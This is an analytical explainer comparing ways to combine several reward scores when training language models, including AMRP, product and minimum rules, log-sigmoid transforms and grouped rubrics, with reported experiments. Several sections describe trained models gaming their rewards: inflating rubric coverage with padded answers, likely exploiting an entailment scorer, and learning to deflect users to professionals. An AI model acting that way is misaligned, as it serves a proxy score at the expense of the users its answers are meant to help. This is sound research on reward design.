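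Chen and colleagues also tried importance values of 1 for fluency, 2 for correctness and 3 for citations. Under the delta rule, fluency gained the most, rising from 24.1 to 33.1, even though it had the lowest importance value. Under the inverse rule, fluency fell slightly. These erratic results suggest that chance differences between runs may be as large as many of the reported gains.

#### AMRP

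The method that Yuan and colleagues propose, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), combines three signals. For each score i, it keeps a moving average of the mean, μi, in which the latest batch counts for a tenth in the mathematics runs. It tracks the standard deviation σi in a similar way, and Δi is the change in μi since the previous step. The signals are:

shortfall: Si = softplus(ks · (average of all the μ − μi))

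volatility: Vi = 1 + λ · σi/(μi + ε)

progress: Pi = softplus(−kp · Δi)

The function softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) turns any number into a positive one. It is 0.69 at zero, approaches 0 for very negative numbers and is close to z for large ones. The weight is each score's share of the combined signals, scaled so that the K weights average 1:

wi = K · SiViPi / (S1V1P1 + ... + SKVKPK)

A score gets more weight if it is lower than the others, varies a lot relative to its mean, or has stopped improving. The last condition is the opposite of DRBO's delta rule. A developer can also multiply each SiViPi by a fixed importance value.

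Take averages close to those at step 40, with 0.10 for accuracy and 0.95 each for format and length. Assume that none of them is changing and that every score is either 0 or 1. With the settings for mathematics (ks = kp = 5 and λ = 1), the shortfall signal is 2.89 for accuracy and 0.22 for the other two, and the volatility signal is 3.97 against 1.23. The weights come out at 2.87 for accuracy and 0.07 each for format and length, so a short wrong answer would earn 0.13 instead of 2. (In GRPO even a weight of 0.07 can determine the advantages when all answers in a group are wrong, as the section on priority explains.)

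The table shows average results on three mathematics benchmarks. The "2:1:1" row gives accuracy twice the weight of each other score.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal, fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| 2:1:1, fixed | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| DRBO, inverse | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
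| DRBO, delta | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Only AMRP improved on the untrained model's accuracy, but its plain average is lower than that of every other trained policy, including the one with equal weights, which lost 18 points of accuracy. Choosing between these policies by their average would repeat a flaw in the training reward, which let gains on other scores outweigh lost accuracy.

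The evidence for AMRP's overall advantage is stronger than the evidence for its design details. The main results come from single runs, and one of the benchmarks has only 30 different problems. Across the settings tested, accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 60.7, well above the 37.5 with equal weights. But λ = 0.5 gave 54.5, while removing the volatility signal altogether gave 56.3, which makes little sense unless chance accounts for a few points. Removing the shortfall or the progress signal lowered accuracy by about 4 points, which may also be partly due to chance. The progress signal in particular can change a weight only modestly, because a moving average of scores between 0 and 1 can shift by at most 0.1 per step.

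A simpler fixed reward with a much higher weight on accuracy might work as well as AMRP. The only unequal fixed weights in the comparison were 2:1:1, far from the 2.87 to 0.07 in the example above. The training algorithm also made a large difference. Compared with equal fixed weights, AMRP raised accuracy from 52.5 to 57.2 under GDPO and from 54.3 to 57.8 under PPO, much smaller gains than under GRPO.

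#### Cited answers and correlated scores

Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions from three retrieved passages, with one score for correctness and one for citations. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, equal fixed weights improved the citations but made the answers less correct:

| Model | Weights | Correctness | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 22.2 | 39.0 |
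| Qwen3-4B | Equal, fixed | 18.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | AMRP | 23.5 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 21.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Equal, fixed | 14.8 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AMRP | 65.3 | 77.0 |

In one example of the problem, the correct answer, Rob Davies, was in the passages, but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry and never gave the name. But on the other dataset, ASQA, fixed weights raised both scores for both models.

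Llama's correctness score tripled under AMRP after training on only 800 questions, while Qwen's barely changed. On ELI5, an entailment model produces this score, which served as both the reward and the test metric. Llama may therefore have learned to raise this score more than it improved its answers. A held-out measure or human ratings could show whether it did.

AMRP made little difference for general instructions, where the scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence were already highly correlated. Qwen's average score was 78.9 with equal weights and 79.5 with AMRP, while Llama's was 81.0 with equal weights and 81.6 with AMRP. ArmoRM again supplied both the reward and the test scores.

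Other methods also report gains from changing the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) found better compromises than fixed weights in fewer training steps, on mathematics and database queries. Reweighting can also fail, as it did in the rubric training described in the section on checklists. *APEX* warns that in GRPO, changing the weights also changes the mean and spread of the rewards, which can make updates larger or smaller from one step to the next.

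AMRP's rule also doesn't account for which aspects matter unless the developer supplies that information. In the mathematics runs, the lowest score happened to be the most important one, but a summariser's lowest score might reflect a minor aspect or a strict scorer. For example, UniEval's averages for human-written summaries are 0.92 for fluency and 0.78 for relevance. With these averages and ks = 5, the shortfall signal alone would give relevance about 65% more weight than fluency, even though the summaries may be equally good on both.

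## Choose the formula: sum, product, minimum or a curve between them

In a weighted sum, the weights fix how much of a gain in one score makes up for a loss in another. With other formulas, that amount can change with the scores, so a gain in faithfulness can count for more when faithfulness is low.

The derivative of the combined reward with respect to one aspect's score is useful for comparing formulas. It measures how fast the reward rises as that score rises. GRPO and PPO use only the reward's value and never calculate this derivative, but it shows how much a small difference in one score matters in a comparison of two similar texts. Dividing one aspect's derivative by another's gives the exchange rate between the two scores.

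### The basic formulas

| Rule | Combined reward R | Derivative with respect to ri |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w1·r1 + ... + wK·rK | wi |
| Product | r1 · r2 · ... · rK | R/ri |
| Geometric mean | (r1 · r2 · ... · rK)^(1/K) | R/(K·ri) |
| Minimum | the lowest score | 1 for the lowest score, 0 for the others |
| Smooth minimum | −(1/k) · log((e^(−k·r1) + ... + e^(−k·rK))/K) | e^(−k·ri) / (e^(−k·r1) + ... + e^(−k·rK)) |
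| Thresholds | 1 if every score reaches its threshold, otherwise 0 | 0, except for a jump at the threshold |

*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on improving drug molecules with language models, derives the entries for the geometric mean and the smooth minimum. Its smooth minimum leaves out the division by K. This shifts every reward by the same amount, so the shift cancels out in GRPO.

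The product and the geometric mean rank texts identically. With either formula, a text whose faithfulness halves keeps the same reward only if the product of its other scores doubles, which is impossible if that product is already above 0.5. The partly invented summary B scores 0.98 for fluency and 0.50 for faithfulness, so a small increase in faithfulness raises its reward 1.96 times as much as the same increase in fluency.

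With the minimum, a high score cannot compensate for a low one, because raising any score except the lowest doesn't change the reward. The smooth minimum moves from the average toward the minimum as k increases from near 0 to very large values. At k = 10, faithfulness accounts for 98% of the total derivative for summary B. For the balanced summary A, each aspect accounts for a third.

A developer can choose k by asking the exchange-rate questions from the previous section. Someone who would need 0.40 of extra fluency to accept a drop in faithfulness from 0.50 to 0.40 has an exchange rate of 4. At a fluency of 0.80 and a faithfulness of 0.45, the rate is 1 for the plain average, 1.8 for the geometric mean and about 4.1 for the smooth minimum with k = 4.

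Thresholds suit requirements that a text either meets or fails. Kuaishou GameMind Lab's *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that combines three yes-or-no scores for a game character's reply. The reply has to follow the formatting rules, contain speech between 1 and 100 characters long, and avoid sentences that closely resemble the character's earlier lines. The reward is the minimum of the three scores, which equals their product because each score is 0 or 1.

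Gao and colleagues use a softer threshold. They convert each property v into σ(a·(v − T)), which is 0.5 at the target T and approaches 1 above it. They set a so that the transition is narrow for properties where a small change matters and wide for the others. This choice of a also puts all properties on a common scale. For a property that should stay within a range, they multiply two such curves, one for each end.

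### The log-sigmoid of the distance from a reference

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a formula for scores from reward models trained on human comparisons:

R = log σ(r1 − ref1) + ... + log σ(rK − refK)

Here refi is the score of a reference text on aspect i. The derivative with respect to ri is σ(refi − ri), which is close to 1 when ri is far below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and about 0.05 three points above it. Improving a weak aspect therefore raises the reward much more than improving a strong one by the same amount.

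The formula follows from a definition of the goal:

1. A text is good on an aspect if people would prefer it to the reference text. Under the preference formula from the first section, the probability of this is σ(ri − refi).
2. The trained policy should write what the reference model would write, but with more probability on good texts. Its target is πref(y) · p(good)^(1/β), where β again sets how close the policy stays to the reference model.
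3. Training on a reward u with a KL penalty of strength β ideally leads to πref(y) · exp(u/β). The two expressions match if u = log p(good).
4. If a text has to be good on every aspect, and the judgements on different aspects are independent, then p(good) is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is the sum above.

The sum of the transformed scores therefore acts as a soft "and". Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two aspects to one with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Both responses have the same total raw score. Under the transformed reward with β = 1, training favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8, because 0.9 · 0.9 is 0.81 and 0.45 · 0.99 is about 0.45.

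High scores on some aspects can still compensate for a low score on another, but only to a limited extent. A text that equals the reference on three aspects gets a reward of 0.5³, or 0.125, which is the probability that it is good on all three. A text whose faithfulness probability is below 0.125 gets a lower reward than that, however well it does on the other two aspects.

The independence in step 4 only has to hold for a given prompt and text. Fluent summaries may tend to be faithful, but knowing how someone judged this summary's fluency must not help predict how they judged its faithfulness. A judge whose score for one quality influences its score for another would violate this assumption. If a scorer already outputs the probability that a text is good, the same argument leads to summing the logarithms of the scores, which ranks texts exactly as the product does.

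Wang and colleagues tested the formula with a small PaLM 2 model as the policy and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They trained with PPO at several KL penalty strengths. In runs with only one reward, the transformed reward beat the raw one at every distance from the starting model. It also reduced two tricks that the raw rewards had encouraged: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional such as a therapist or lawyer.

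For both rewards together, the researchers compared the formula with the best of nine weighted sums. A response won if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed rewards won more often at every distance from the starting model. They did so even close to it, where there was little reward hacking, so the researchers attribute the advantage to the "and" effect. Further away, the weighted sum's results got worse and the gap widened.

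The size of the advantage in ordinary use is less certain. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the two models used in the reward, so it may share some of their errors. Requiring a win on both aspects also favours a formula designed to do well on both.

The reference has to depend on the prompt, because human comparisons only determine the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. A raw score of 0 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. In a helpfulness test, using 0 as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward, and subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference. When training on helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. For harmlessness, they based it on variations of "I can't answer that".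 The references also act as weights, since a lower reference makes an aspect's reward level off sooner.

### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from economics instead. The Inada conditions describe how much satisfaction a person gets from a good such as bread. More bread is always better, but each extra piece adds less, and the first crumbs are worth an enormous amount to someone who has none. The transformation of a score r, with threshold t, is

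I(r) = b · (r − t) for r at or below t

I(r) = ((r − t + 1)^(1−c) − 1)/(1 − c) for r above t, or log(r − t + 1) if c = 1

The derivative is b below the threshold t and (r − t + 1)^(−c) above it. A larger b increases the penalty for low scores, and a larger c makes high scores level off faster. The developer transforms some or all of the scores, then adds them up.

The formula only partly follows the economic idea. Its slope is constant below the threshold, so a one-point gain adds the same reward at a very low score as at a mediocre one. Above the threshold, with c = 1, the reward keeps growing slowly without limit, whereas the log-sigmoid levels off.

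In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on helpfulness and harmlessness, transforming only the harmlessness score (b = 2, c = 1, t = 0). An AI judge compared its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties, and the model trained with the transformed score won 75% of the rest. Its win rate is 61% if a tie counts as half a win. On helpfulness, its win rate is 52% whether ties are excluded or counted as half a win.

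| Slope b | Curvature c | Harmlessness, ties as half | Helpfulness, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 57% | 27% |
| 2 | 0 | 57% | 59% |

With b = 2 and c = 0, the transformation is two straight lines that meet at the threshold, and its two percentages average slightly higher than those of the full transformation. The curve above the threshold therefore did little for overall quality. Used alone, with b = 1, the curve made the model so evasive that helpfulness collapsed.

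An earlier version of the paper, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), includes results that cast doubt on even the main finding. With b = 1 and c = 0, the transformation reduces to r − t, so changing t only subtracts a constant from every reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. But when this transformation was applied to the helpfulness reward, the new model won 75% of the decided harmlessness comparisons at t = −3 and 47% at t = −5. A change that should have had no effect matched the main finding, so much of the reported gain could be due to chance differences between runs.

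### The three summaries under each rule

The two transformations in the table use 0.7 as the reference or threshold for every aspect. The log-sigmoid needs a wider scale than 0 to 1, so its input is ten times each score's distance from 0.7. The Inada row uses b = 2 and c = 1. The last column replaces summary A with a weaker balanced summary that scores 0.74 on all three aspects.

| Rule | A: balanced | B: partly invented | C: copied | Balanced at 0.74 |
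|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.800 | **0.817** | 0.767 | 0.740 |
| Product | **0.512** | 0.475 | 0.413 | 0.405 |
| Smooth minimum (k = 10) | **0.800** | 0.608 | 0.646 | 0.740 |
| Minimum | **0.800** | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.740 |
| Log-sigmoid | **−0.94** | −2.25 | −2.22 | −1.54 |
| Inada | **0.286** | 0.086 | 0.011 | 0.118 |

Only the average ranks B first. A little curvature is enough to change this, since the smooth minimum ranks A first at any k above about 0.65.

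The formula also affects how training treats the texts that don't rank first. If A, B and C form a GRPO group, the product gives them advantages of +1.10, +0.21 and −1.32. Training would then make texts like B more likely, because B's reward is above the group's average. The minimum gives B an advantage of −0.89, which would make such texts less likely. A developer who wants to discourage invented statements should therefore check the sign of B's advantage as well as its rank.

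### A balanced summary that no weights can select

If the weaker balanced summary replaces A, the plain average ranks it last, and no choice of weights can rank it first. B is less faithful than it and C is less coherent, so neither beats it on every aspect. But a policy that writes B half the time and C the other half averages 0.865 for fluency, 0.76 for coherence and 0.75 for faithfulness, all above the balanced summary's 0.74.

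This mixture has a higher weighted sum than the balanced summary, whatever the weights. The mixture's weighted sum is the average of B's and C's, so at least one of B and C must also have a higher weighted sum than the balanced summary. Standardising the scores separately doesn't change this, because the result is still a weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues made the same point with two aspects, as the second section described. The balanced summary is on the Pareto front, but in a part that curves inward between B and C, and a weighted sum can only select points on the parts that curve outward.

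The minimum, the log-sigmoid, the Inada transformation and the smooth minimum (at any k above about 2.8) all select the balanced summary, but the product ranks it last. The deeper the dent, the more curvature a formula needs to select the balanced summary. The product is often used to limit compensation, but here it still ranks a summary with a faithfulness of 0.50 above the balanced one because the other two scores are nearly perfect.

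Whether the mixture is worse depends on what the developer wants to protect. The average of the per-text minimums is 0.525 for the mixture (halfway between 0.50 and 0.55) and 0.74 for the balanced summary. The minimum of the averages is 0.75 for the mixture, which makes it slightly better. Someone who reads one summary cares about the first measure, since that reader gets either invented facts or a jumble of copied sentences. Training on the minimum of each text's scores also raises this measure. The minimum of the averages can be high even if every text has a serious fault, so a table of average scores per aspect cannot show whether a minimum rule has worked.

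Gao and colleagues offer the same geometric explanation for the failure of averages in their experiments with molecules. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to improve some properties of a molecule while keeping the others stable. The success rate is the share of molecules that met all these requirements:

| Training | Formula | Success rate | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.7% | 0.58 |
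| GRPO | average | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO | geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO | geometric mean, soft thresholds | 48.9% | 0.59 |
| GDPO | average | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO | smooth minimum | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| GDPO | smooth minimum, soft thresholds | 47.0% | 0.59 |

The formula itself seems to matter, although the GRPO rows alone don't show this, because the raw properties have very different scales and no run averages them after the soft thresholds. GDPO standardises each property before combining them, so unequal scales can't explain why the average did even worse there. As in the test by Wang and colleagues, the success measure requires all the properties at once, which favours the curved formulas.

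### What the alternatives cost

The ranking by product depends on where each scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, a summary rated 5, 5 and 2 has a product of 50 and beats one rated 4, 4 and 3, with 48. If 1 is subtracted from every score so that the scale starts at 0, the products become 16 and 18, and the second summary wins. A zero on one aspect also makes the whole product zero, however good the text is otherwise. Negative scores make a product meaningless, since two of them multiply to a positive number. Gao and colleagues therefore switched to the smooth minimum for GDPO, where standardised scores are negative about half the time.

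Products also amplify noise. If five equal scores each have an independent error of 10%, their product has an error of about 22%, while their average has an error of 4.5%. *FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to give emotional support in conversations that include images, avoids a full product for this reason. Its reward averages three scores for understanding the user, then multiplies the average by a score for the support strategy and one for the final response. A reply with a useless strategy gets no reward, but misreading one facial expression reduces the reward only partly. When the researchers replaced this rule with an additive one, most automatic measures got slightly worse. For example, METEOR, which measures overlap with a reference reply, fell from 20.6 to 20.0.

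A minimum depends entirely on one score, so all of that scorer's noise reaches the reward. Noise also lowers the minimum of a balanced text more than that of an uneven one. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Any of A's three scores could be the lowest, so its expected minimum drops from 0.80 to about 0.715. B's minimum stays near 0.50 because its other scores are much higher. A's lead therefore shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.215.

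The minimum also rewards improvement only in the lowest-scoring aspect. If relevance is the lowest score for every summary in a group, differences in faithfulness have no effect on the advantages. This can continue throughout training if the relevance scorer rates everything strictly. The section on priority describes a test in which a minimum rule failed and compares the rule with gates and constraints.

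Strict conjunctions give little signal early in training. If a text has to pass three independent tests and the policy passes each 30% of the time, only 2.7% of texts pass all three. About 80% of groups of eight then contain no successful text, so every reward and advantage in those groups is 0. With the average of the three tests, nearly every group would have some variation in reward. At a pass rate of 90% per test, the conjunction gives uniform rewards in only about 8% of groups. The game characters' reward avoided the problem of low pass rates because Kuaishou GameMind Lab applied it after ordinary fine-tuning, to faults that the model made only some of the time. The section on checklists covers applying such rules to groups of criteria.

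### The minimum and gradient projection in summarisation

Ryu and colleagues compared several ways of combining UniEval's four scores. They fine-tuned BART and T5 models with up to about 400 million parameters to summarise, then trained each with PPO on 10,000 documents from either CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset, or BillSum, a collection of legislative bills. They averaged the results over three runs.

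The first method rewards each summary with the lowest of its four scores. Ryu and colleagues consider rescaling unnecessary because one model, UniEval, produces all four. But UniEval tends to give lower scores for relevance than for fluency, so relevance will often be the lowest score even when a summary is equally good on both.

The second method never forms a combined reward. It calculates a separate gradient for each aspect, which is the change to the model's parameters that would raise that aspect's reward fastest. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, meaning that a small step along one would lower the other aspect's reward. Gradient projection then removes the conflicting part of gradient gp:

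new gp = gp − (gp · gq / (gq · gq)) · gq

For example, if gp is (2, 1) and gq is (−1, 1), their dot product is −1 and the new gp is (1.5, 1.5). The new gp has a dot product of zero with gq, so to a first approximation, following it doesn't change the score for aspect q. The method does the same for the other pairs and adds up the results. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both become zero. Projection therefore doesn't determine which compromise on the Pareto front training reaches, and where training ends depends partly on where it started.

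The table includes two simpler methods the researchers tried on BillSum. One adds the four rewards, and the other adds four separately calculated PPO losses. QuestEval, which was not used in training, generates questions from the summary and looks for the answers in the document, then does the reverse.

| Data and model | Method | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Relevance | Average | QuestEval |
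|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, BART-base | before training | 0.963 | 0.952 | 0.850 | 0.702 | 0.867 | 0.594 |
| | minimum | 0.955 | 0.958 | 0.894 | 0.734 | 0.885 | 0.555 |
| | projection | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.896 | 0.750 | 0.891 | 0.556 |
| Bills, BART-large | before training | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.864 | 0.424 |
| | sum of rewards | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.465 | 0.916 | 0.809 | 0.448 |
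| | sum of losses | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.431 |
| | minimum | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 0.435 |
| | projection | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.886 | 0.432 |

On the news data, the average of the four UniEval scores used in training rose from 0.867 to 0.885 with the minimum and to 0.891 with projection. UniEval's faithfulness score also rose slightly. The results on held-out measures were mixed. QuestEval fell by almost 0.04, far more than the variation between runs, while BERTScore improved from 0.877 to 0.896.

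On the bills, QuestEval rose by 0.003 to 0.011 for all three models with both methods, even though the summaries also got shorter. One BART model's average length fell from 73 words to 39 with the minimum and 37 with projection. Shorter summaries contain answers to fewer questions about the document, but this probably doesn't explain the drop on news by itself.

Human ratings also favoured the trained models, though only on bills. Three experts familiar with government documents rated summaries of ten bills from 0 to 5:

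| Model | Easy to understand | Consistent with the document | Only important content | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART before training | 4.11 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 3.76 |
| Minimum | 4.73 | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.74 |
| Projection | 4.80 | 4.42 | 4.55 | 4.75 |

The gain in consistency matters most because human raters found it, and shortening a summary doesn't necessarily make it more consistent. Nobody rated the news summaries, where QuestEval scores had fallen, so it is unclear whether those got better or worse.

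The researchers attribute the poor result of the summed rewards to imbalance, as fluency collapsed while the other three scores rose. Gains in some scores offsetting losses in another cannot be the whole explanation, because the average also fell, from 0.864 to 0.809, and so did the total that the policy was trained to raise. One possible cause is that a sum of four scores is about four times as large as a single score, which makes an unchanged KL penalty about four times weaker relative to the reward.

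Adding the losses is probably a fairer test of averaging. If each loss includes its own KL penalty, as in the projection method, the penalty grows along with the reward. Adding the losses raised all four scores and reached an average of 0.878. The minimum and projection scored only 0.008 higher, and their averages varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.003. The results therefore support using either method, but they are only weak evidence against a well-tuned average. The optimiser mattered more in one check on the news data, where projection reached 0.869 with plain gradient descent and 0.891 with Adam.

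### Combining after the reward

Projection combines the aspects when updating the model. A developer can instead train one policy per aspect and combine the policies when generating text. Ryu and colleagues cite a 2023 system by Su and colleagues that blends separate policies for importance, redundancy and length to summarise several documents at once.

The formula for an ideally trained policy, from step 3 of the log-sigmoid derivation, shows what one kind of blending achieves. Suppose policy i has learned from reward ui alone, so that it gives a text y a probability proportional to πref(y) · exp(ui/β). Raise each policy's probability to the power wi, with weights that add up to 1, and multiply:

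π1(y)^w1 · ... · πK(y)^wK is proportional to πref(y) · exp((w1·u1 + ... + wK·uK)/β)

This is the policy that training on the weighted sum would have produced. The developer can change the weights without retraining. But if the policies were trained on raw scores, a high score can still make up for a low one, and no weights will favour the balanced summary at 0.74 over both B and C. If each policy was trained on a log-sigmoid reward, the blend acts as a soft "and" instead. Language models write one token at a time, and multiplying the policies' probabilities for each token only approximates the formula. Every policy also has to run for every text. Choosing one policy at random for each text takes less compute but produces the mixture of lopsided summaries.

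Other training methods learn directly from pairs of texts marked as better and worse. Wang and colleagues point out that these methods still need a rule for deciding which text is better overall. They suggest training a reward model for each aspect, combining the scores and ranking sampled texts by the total. Transforming each score with the log-sigmoid before adding them can change this ranking, although it would never change a ranking based on a single aspect. In their tests, picking the best of up to 191 responses by the transformed sum also gave more responses that were good on both aspects than picking by the weighted sum.

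To combine preferences within each group, Ren and colleagues rank the candidate replies separately on each aspect and turn the ranks into advantages. In a group of four, these are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, from best to worst. They then shrink the positive advantages of replies with a low combined reward and leave the negative ones unchanged. For example, if the reply that best reads the user's emotion has a combined reward a fifth as high as the group's best, its advantage for that aspect falls from +1.5 to +0.42.

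Each advantage then applies only to the part of the output that it concerns, such as the sentences about emotion in the model's reasoning. Removing this step lowered METEOR from 20.6 to 18.6, while replacing the multiplicative rule with an additive one lowered it to 20.0. The approach needs an output with a separate part for each aspect. A summary doesn't have such parts, although a developer could apply a faithfulness score to the sentence that contains the error.

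## Check what a summed checklist pays for

A rubric is specific to one prompt, so it can include requirements that broad aspects such as relevance miss. But it also adds many more small scores, and the policy can sacrifice some of them to raise others.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The reward was the normalised weighted sum of the judge's marks:

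R = (w1·s1 + w2·s2 + ... + wm·sm) / (w1 + w2 + ... + wm)

Each s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. This division has no effect in GRPO, because all texts in a group have the same rubric.

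One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends 400 units instead of the reference answer's 150 but meets every other criterion would score 0.81 (4.3/5.3). An answer that gives the right dose but leaves out the calculation steps and the patient's data would score 0.74 (3.9/5.3), so training would favour the wrong dose.

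*Rubrics as Rewards* calls this sum explicit aggregation and compares it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation produced the best models overall. The sum gives the developer more control, but the researchers found that fixed weights "can be brittle".

### Every criterion has a fixed price

Suppose the policy meets criterion i with probability pi, and W is the total weight. The expected reward under the sum is

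(w1/W)·p1 + (w2/W)·p2 + ... + (wm/W)·pm

Raising pi by 0.1 always adds 0.1·wi/W to the reward, no matter how hard the criterion is to meet. The policy can therefore gain reward most easily on criteria that need little new ability.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives an example from a medical training set. A user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing the warning signs that call for emergency help has a weight of 10, and stating that the pain followed a car accident has a weight of 8. A response therefore gets 80% as much credit for repeating what the user wrote as for listing those signs.

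### Higher coverage, worse answers

To see how this incentive affects training, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics for 300 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. They then measured two scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, similar to the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians and not used in training. They assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

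Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tested it every 50 steps, more than half of the drop in appropriateness had happened by step 50.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in a long text.

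DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an AI judge, produced these scores. On answers that physicians had also rated, it agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (balanced accuracy of 0.62 against 0.65). The untrained model's medical answers also won when the judges were given no rubric, in 66% of decided comparisons with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge and 94% with GPT-5.6-luna. The size of the drop is less certain, because a judge from the same family as the one used in training put it at only 8 points, from 78.0 to 69.8.

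### Test the reward by editing answers

The researchers also found signs of the problem without training anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in ways that mirror what trained policies do, and recorded how the reward changed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the changes under the plain sum were:

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct material that no criterion asks for | +22.7 |
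| Name a concrete item from the checklist without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by no more than paraphrasing changed it, even though paraphrasing leaves everything important intact. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops the recommendation and names one more item gains about 6 points.

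A developer can run the same test on a summariser with a few hundred existing summaries. Useful edits include deleting the main finding, mentioning a name from the source without saying why it matters, inserting an invented detail, and paraphrasing a sentence. If a harmful edit raises the reward more than a paraphrase does, training will probably reinforce it.

### Group criteria that must hold together

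The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. Each group's weight is the sum of its members' weights, and it counts only if all its criteria hold:

R = (W1·G1 + ... + WK·GK) / (W1 + ... + WK)

Gk is 1 if every criterion in group k holds and 0 otherwise. The 32 criteria for the car accident become four groups: recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected examinations (36) and clear communication (20). A language model rewrites each group as one description ending with a failure clause, which names something that cancels the group's credit. A response loses credit for the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. The training judge then gives one yes-or-no verdict per group.

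If the criteria in a group hold independently, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to pi is

(Wk/W) · (product of the other probabilities in group k)

A criterion therefore earns credit in proportion to the chance that the policy meets all the others in its group. For example, four equally weighted criteria might together have 40% of the total weight, with the policy meeting three of them 90% of the time and the fourth 5% of the time. Under the plain sum, the derivative of expected reward with respect to each criterion's pass rate is 0.10. When the criteria are grouped, it is 0.016 for an easy criterion (0.4 · 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.05) and 0.29 for the hard one (0.4 · 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.9), which is 18 times as large.

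As with other strict conjunctions, the drawback is that success becomes rare. The policy in this example meets all four criteria less than 4% of the time. Assuming independence is also a simplification, because the judge reads one description and gives one verdict.

Grouping changed the results of the edit test. When the original criteria were grouped without rewording, naming an item changed the reward by −0.3 instead of +7.3. Under ProRubric, a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2, perhaps because many of the affected groups had already failed for other reasons.

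### Change one part of the reward at a time

To test whether adding up the marks caused the drop in appropriateness, the researchers retrained the smaller model with different versions of the reward. Each result is the average of three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
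| Plain sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Plain sum, strong KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Plain sum, added appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, all criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

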